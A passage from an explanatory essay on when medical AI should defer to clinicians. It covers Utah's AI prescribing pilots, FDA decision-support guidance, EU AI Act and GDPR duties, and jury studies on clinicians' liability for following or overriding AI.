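The new casualty in the earlier example was almost equally similar to casualty A, whom medics treated at once, and casualty B, whom they left to wait. If the other three cases are also divided between immediate treatment and waiting, a person should decide. The tablet can show her A and B as the reason it passed the decision to her, and she can look for differences between them.

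For decisions with a right answer, designers can set the limits by testing. They hide each past case in turn, let the software decide it from the others, and count the errors at each level of similarity and agreement. Suppose that when four of the five similar cases agree, the software is wrong on 9 per cent of decisions and clinicians are wrong on 4 per cent of the same decisions. The deferral rule with costs of 100 and 2 would then require all five to agree.

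The procedure is most useful where the deferral rule fails, because counting how often medics agreed doesn't require knowing the right answer. If five medics made the same choice for five similar casualties, there is little sign that good medics would disagree about the next one. If they split three to two, the choice may well depend on priorities. The sepsis research by Sivaraman and colleagues gives some support for such a boundary, because their AI lost its advantage over physicians when the plausible treatments differed widely.

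However, agreement can mislead if the five medics shared a bad habit, if a designer deleted the dissenting cases that should have stopped the AI, or if the records omit the feature that makes the new casualty different.

The AI can also pass a decision to a person only if someone is available to make it. A lone medic with three casualties has to make the decision herself while two of them wait. She or her commander could settle some conflicts between priorities before the incident. If they decide, for example, that medics should finish a dressing unless another casualty is about to bleed to death, the AI only has to judge how serious the bleeding is.

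### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah's pilots, people set the boundary by hand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. In the formula, this means starting where *C* is small. If an error with an acne cream counts as 20 units and a review still counts as 2, the AI's error rate can be up to 10 percentage points higher than a physician's before the case should go to her.

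The company Nolla Health launched the acne pilot in October 2026. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and the AI then chooses from the eight permitted creams and gels. It must stop or pass the case to a person if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a condition that makes the medicines unsafe.

In Utah's pilot, physicians approve the AI's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them afterwards up to the 500th, and then check monthly samples. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently give the advance approval, and the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. In the third stage, a physician also checks every side effect and every case the AI referred to a physician. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests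 AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews followed by weekly samples, but the state's own page matches the schedule given here.) To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. A severe adverse event at any stage returns every prescription to physician review.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases before the launch. No results from the pilot itself seem to have appeared yet.

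In the older pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 31 per cent of the cases the AI passed to them hadn't needed a physician.

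Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a higher figure of 97 per cent for renewals accepted by at least one of two physicians. The second physician looked at a case when the first wanted more information. This figure is weak evidence, because if each physician objected to a random 9 per cent of renewals, at least one of any two would still accept 99 per cent. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, a physician reading its summary might not know anything was missing. The state has begun an independent review.

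The AI's caution looks sensible under the deferral rule. About 9 in every 100 requests went to a physician unnecessarily, a loss of roughly 17 units at 2 units each. If an error counts as a loss of 100 units, the caution is justified if it prevents at least one error in about every 575 requests. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more requests, but the state said it was in no rush for that.

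About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The company had rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later. It has since tightened one condition for advancing the pilot, which now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines rather than 250 in total. This is an improvement because 250 renewals made up mostly of blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence about antidepressants.

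Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it had begun, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a prescription renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. If so, comparing the AI's decision on whether to renew with a physician's misses part of what the patient loses when the AI handles the renewal. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged pilots make human review episodic instead of continuous.

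### Staged evidence or an explanation each time

Utah's staged approach tests whether the AI has performed well enough to be given the authority to act, whereas an explanation helps someone judge a single decision. The staged approach seems better for acne cream. Once the AI prescribes alone, at least some of its decisions reach the patient before a physician sees them, and later physicians may never see most of them. Few experts would read an explanation attached to each decision.

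The stages can still miss many errors. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about one patient in 170, at 95 per cent confidence. Later sampling is weaker. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random tenth has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 10. Explanations could help reviewers choose which prescriptions to check. For example, they could identify prescriptions that depended heavily on a blurred photograph, as long as the explanations were faithful.

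The evidence also applies only to the version that doctors tested. In commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford law and health policy professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny. An AI that passed testing with eight creams should have to go through full testing again before it is used for tablets.

Mass-casualty incidents are too rare and too different from one another for an army to test a triage AI this way, with physicians approving its first hundred real decisions and then checking the next four hundred. The army could collect some of the evidence in exercises and ordinary emergency care, such as by comparing the AI's estimates of blood loss with later measurements. But exercises can't show whether the AI was right to put the leg wound ahead of the chest wound, so the medic still needs to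 see which priority it used, or to have chosen that priority herself beforehand.

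## What do the law and professional responsibility require?

Under both American and European law, clinicians are expected to be able to judge an AI's advice for themselves, but the law can't ensure they have time to do so. US regulators therefore regulate software for urgent decisions more strictly. EU law includes duties of transparency and human oversight, but most don't apply to medical AI until late 2027 or 2028. If a patient is harmed, the clinician is still the person most likely to be held responsible.

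### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current, non-binding guidance, explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software must meet all of them:

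1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

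The last condition works as a legal standard for explanations. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and pointing out missing or unexpected patient data. Developers don't have to show how a neural network calculates its output. But in one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because clinicians can't see which variables most influenced its advice. Another tool ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, and fails partly because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. A similar tool for cancer drugs passes, and it does identify the best-matching studies. Case-based reasoning should therefore suit this condition well, provided the developer also discloses how they tested the system.

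Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the condition. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Small differences in a tool's purpose can therefore change how the FDA treats it.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
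|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time readings, to guide immediate action |

Alarms for sepsis or stroke are also devices, even if they use only the patient's record. The medic's tablet would count as a device both because it analyses sensor signals and because she has only half a minute to decide. Software that listens for cardiac arrests on emergency calls would also count because the decision is urgent, and perhaps because the FDA counts only licensed, registered or certified people as health professionals, which may exclude some dispatchers.

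The FDA's 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent software under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving it to the fourth leaves the overall approach unchanged, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The category seems to extend well beyond decisions made in seconds, since the FDA's examples include software that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospitalization.

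So better explanations can't exempt an emergency tool from device regulation. That seems right, given how rarely explanations have helped clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. The exemption itself is harder to defend, because it assumes that clinicians with the time and information to review advice will review it well. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians mostly followed biased models even when heatmaps exposed the bias. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the condition. Such testing would be more convincing if it included wrong advice.

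### What counts as high-risk in Europe

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and medical AI can become high-risk in two ways. One is through device law. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent assessor must approve, according to the lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). In practice, this covers most devices of moderate risk or above (Class IIa and higher), such as software that looks for disease in scans.

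The other way is through Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the list includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or triages emergency patients. Draft guidelines from May 2026 exclude tools that only transcribe emergency calls or manage appointments. The medic's tablet is outside the Act if only the military uses it, but the Act would cover an ambulance service using the same software.

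For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility between the developer and the organisation using the AI:

- **Information (Article 13).** Developers must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks.
- **Oversight (Article 14).** Developers must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
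- **Use (Article 26).** Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. For uses listed in Annex III, they must also tell patients that the AI is helping to make decisions about them.

None of these articles says how long the overseer must have, although the Act does require oversight to suit the risks and the setting.

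The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Patients' right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for emergency-call, dispatch and triage AI under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI that is high-risk under device law | 2 August 2028 |
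| Duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore buy an exempt triage tool in 2029 if the same model first went on sale before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly since.

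Device developers may also face fewer duties. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that developers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. The Commission can limit the articles on information and oversight in this way, but not Article 26, so hospitals would keep their own duties. A separate reform would go further and move AI requirements into device law. caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, but asked for rules on documentation and human oversight in health institutions. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, had warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)).

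### The patient's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system significantly affects a person and she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital must explain what happened, which is different from explaining how the model works.

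Whether a patient has this right depends on how the law classifies the software. A patient whom an AI placed low in an emergency queue may have it, but a patient whose tumour an AI missed on a scan doesn't, because scan-reading software isn't in Annex III. Some triage software is also a medical device, and the draft guidelines class it as high-risk under device law. It is unclear whether patients would then keep the right, since it depends on Annex III.

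The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since August, but few patients can probably use it yet. Read literally, the exemption for systems put on the market before December 2027 covers the whole Act, including Article 86, and every triage system now in use went on the market before that date.

According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, data-protection law gives patients a separate right, which takes priority where both apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, but when the decision uses health data, the organisation generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also protect the patient's interests, for instance by letting her ask for a human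 review and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

These rules may still apply even if a person approves each decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a triage score that nurses almost always follow might also be an automated decision, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

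Lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in 2025, in a case brought by an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient.

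### Following or overriding the AI

AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that US negligence law generally holds the physician responsible even when AI was involved. Vendors face limited legal exposure, and hospitals may share liability depending on the facts. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI so far. According to Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, they will probably ask the same questions they have asked about electronic health records, including whether the clinician critically evaluated the output and whether a similarly trained physician would have acted the same way.

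Because there are so few cases, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In an experiment led by Kevin Tobia, 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI advised a physician on treatment (HealthExec). The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected its advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, according to Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021). When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice protected physicians no more than accepting it, although legal scholars had thought accepting it would be riskier.

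A newer experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested how jurors judge a radiologist who overrides a correct AI. The 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI's warning, and in the other she read it both before and after the warning. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors given the first version thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53 per cent of those given the second. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

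The patient suffered the same injury either way, so jurors were giving the radiologist credit for her procedure. Even when she read the scan first, though, more than half of them decided against her. Reading first also keeps her opinion independent of the AI's, which is a good reason to do it whatever jurors think.

Earlier work by the same team found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if she had agreed with the AI, and that learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too severe. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a flagged scan shows a bleed. Missing a bleed would do the patient 100 units of harm, and a follow-up scan would do 3. She should override the flag, because the expected harm of doing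 so is only 2 units. But if being sued for ignoring a correct warning would do her another 100 units of harm, the expected harm of overriding rises to 4, and she orders an unnecessary scan because of her own legal risk.

These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on Tobia's study, points out in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and how jurors influence one another. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, though the lawyers negotiating presumably consider what a jury would do.

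Vendors may soon face more claims in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

### Whom a recorded justification protects

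Michael Bernstein and Brian Sheppard, researchers from the radiology study, recommended careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026). None of these jury experiments tested whether a written reason helps. Whom it helps probably depends on what the record contains.

A tick-box stating "I have reviewed the basis for this recommendation" would mainly protect the vendor. The vendor could cite it to argue that the clinician made the decision, but it would not show that she had the time or information to review anything.

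A clinician is better protected if she records her own opinion before seeing the AI's and gives a specific reason for any disagreement. A note such as "Overrode bleed alert, bright area is an old calcification also visible in 2024" shows that she considered the warning. The note could hurt her if the bright area turns out to be a bleed, because it proves that she saw the alert and dismissed it, but she would be worse off with no answer when a lawyer asks why.

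A patient needs to know what the AI recommended, which version produced the advice, what data it had and what the clinician did next. Without these facts, a hospital can hardly explain the AI's role to her, and neither of them can show that the software was at fault. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since a patient may not discover a missed cancer for years.

A justification written by a language model could harm a patient's legal case. If the software adds a fluent paragraph of medical reasons to the patient's notes, a court may believe those were the reasons for the decision when neither the model nor the clinician used them. Hospitals should label such text as AI-generated and keep the raw output beside it.

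In an emergency, the software has to do most of the recording. It can store what the medic's tablet displayed and when, and which casualty she treated next. She can add her reasons later, marked with the time she wrote them, because people easily mistake a justification they thought of afterwards for the reason they acted.

### Is an explanation owed to the patient?

Clinicians have professional duties to their patients regardless of what the law requires. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that medical AI needs explicability as a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. London, who values proven accuracy above readable models, represents the opposing view that validation and monitoring are enough. Blackman and Veerapen found that much of the literature divides between these two positions.

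The two sides disagree first about consent. Floridi's side argues that a patient can't properly consent to a treatment if neither she nor her doctor can find out why the AI proposed it. London's side replies that she needs to understand the likely benefits and harms, which testing can establish. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already diagnose idiopathic diseases, whose cause nobody knows, and make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment in both situations.

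This is a good reply when the AI is predicting something, but it works less well when the AI's advice depends on priorities. Suppose an AI recommends comfort care over surgery because its designers gave quality of life more weight than length of life. A patient who would choose the extra months needs to know about that weighting, and cannot learn about it from an accuracy figure.

In the debate over a doctor's duty of care, supporters of explanation say that evidence-based medicine requires a doctor to judge whether the evidence fits her patient, so she has to know what an AI's advice is based on. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI to clinical practice guidelines and argue that a doctor can use an unexplained tool without being less diligent, provided she checks that its training data fits her patient and weighs its output against other evidence.

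Comparing an AI's advice to a clinical guideline is fair as long as the doctor has time to check the advice. However, she can see which line of a guideline applies to her patient, while she can't see whether an opaque model based its advice on one faulty reading. In an emergency she may have no time to check either, and her patient's safety then depends on earlier validation, which has to test clinicians using the AI, not just the AI. Critics of London's view point out that people respond differently to an algorithm than to their own judgement, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee better care.

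On fairness, some people want patients to be able to challenge the reasoning behind a decision, and others want someone to check the process that produced it. The two approaches catch different mistakes. An audit of 10,000 patients could show that a triage system underestimates how ill women are, which no woman could learn from the explanation of her own score. But the audit probably won't reveal that one patient's record wrongly lists severe lung disease, while an explanation that mentions the disease lets her or her family correct it.

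Neither approach can prove that the medic was right to treat the leg before the chest wound. Her patients, or their families, can still reasonably ask which priority decided the order. An ambulance service or an army could answer much of that question in advance by publishing the priorities its AI follows. This would take no time during the emergency and would let people object before the software is used on them.
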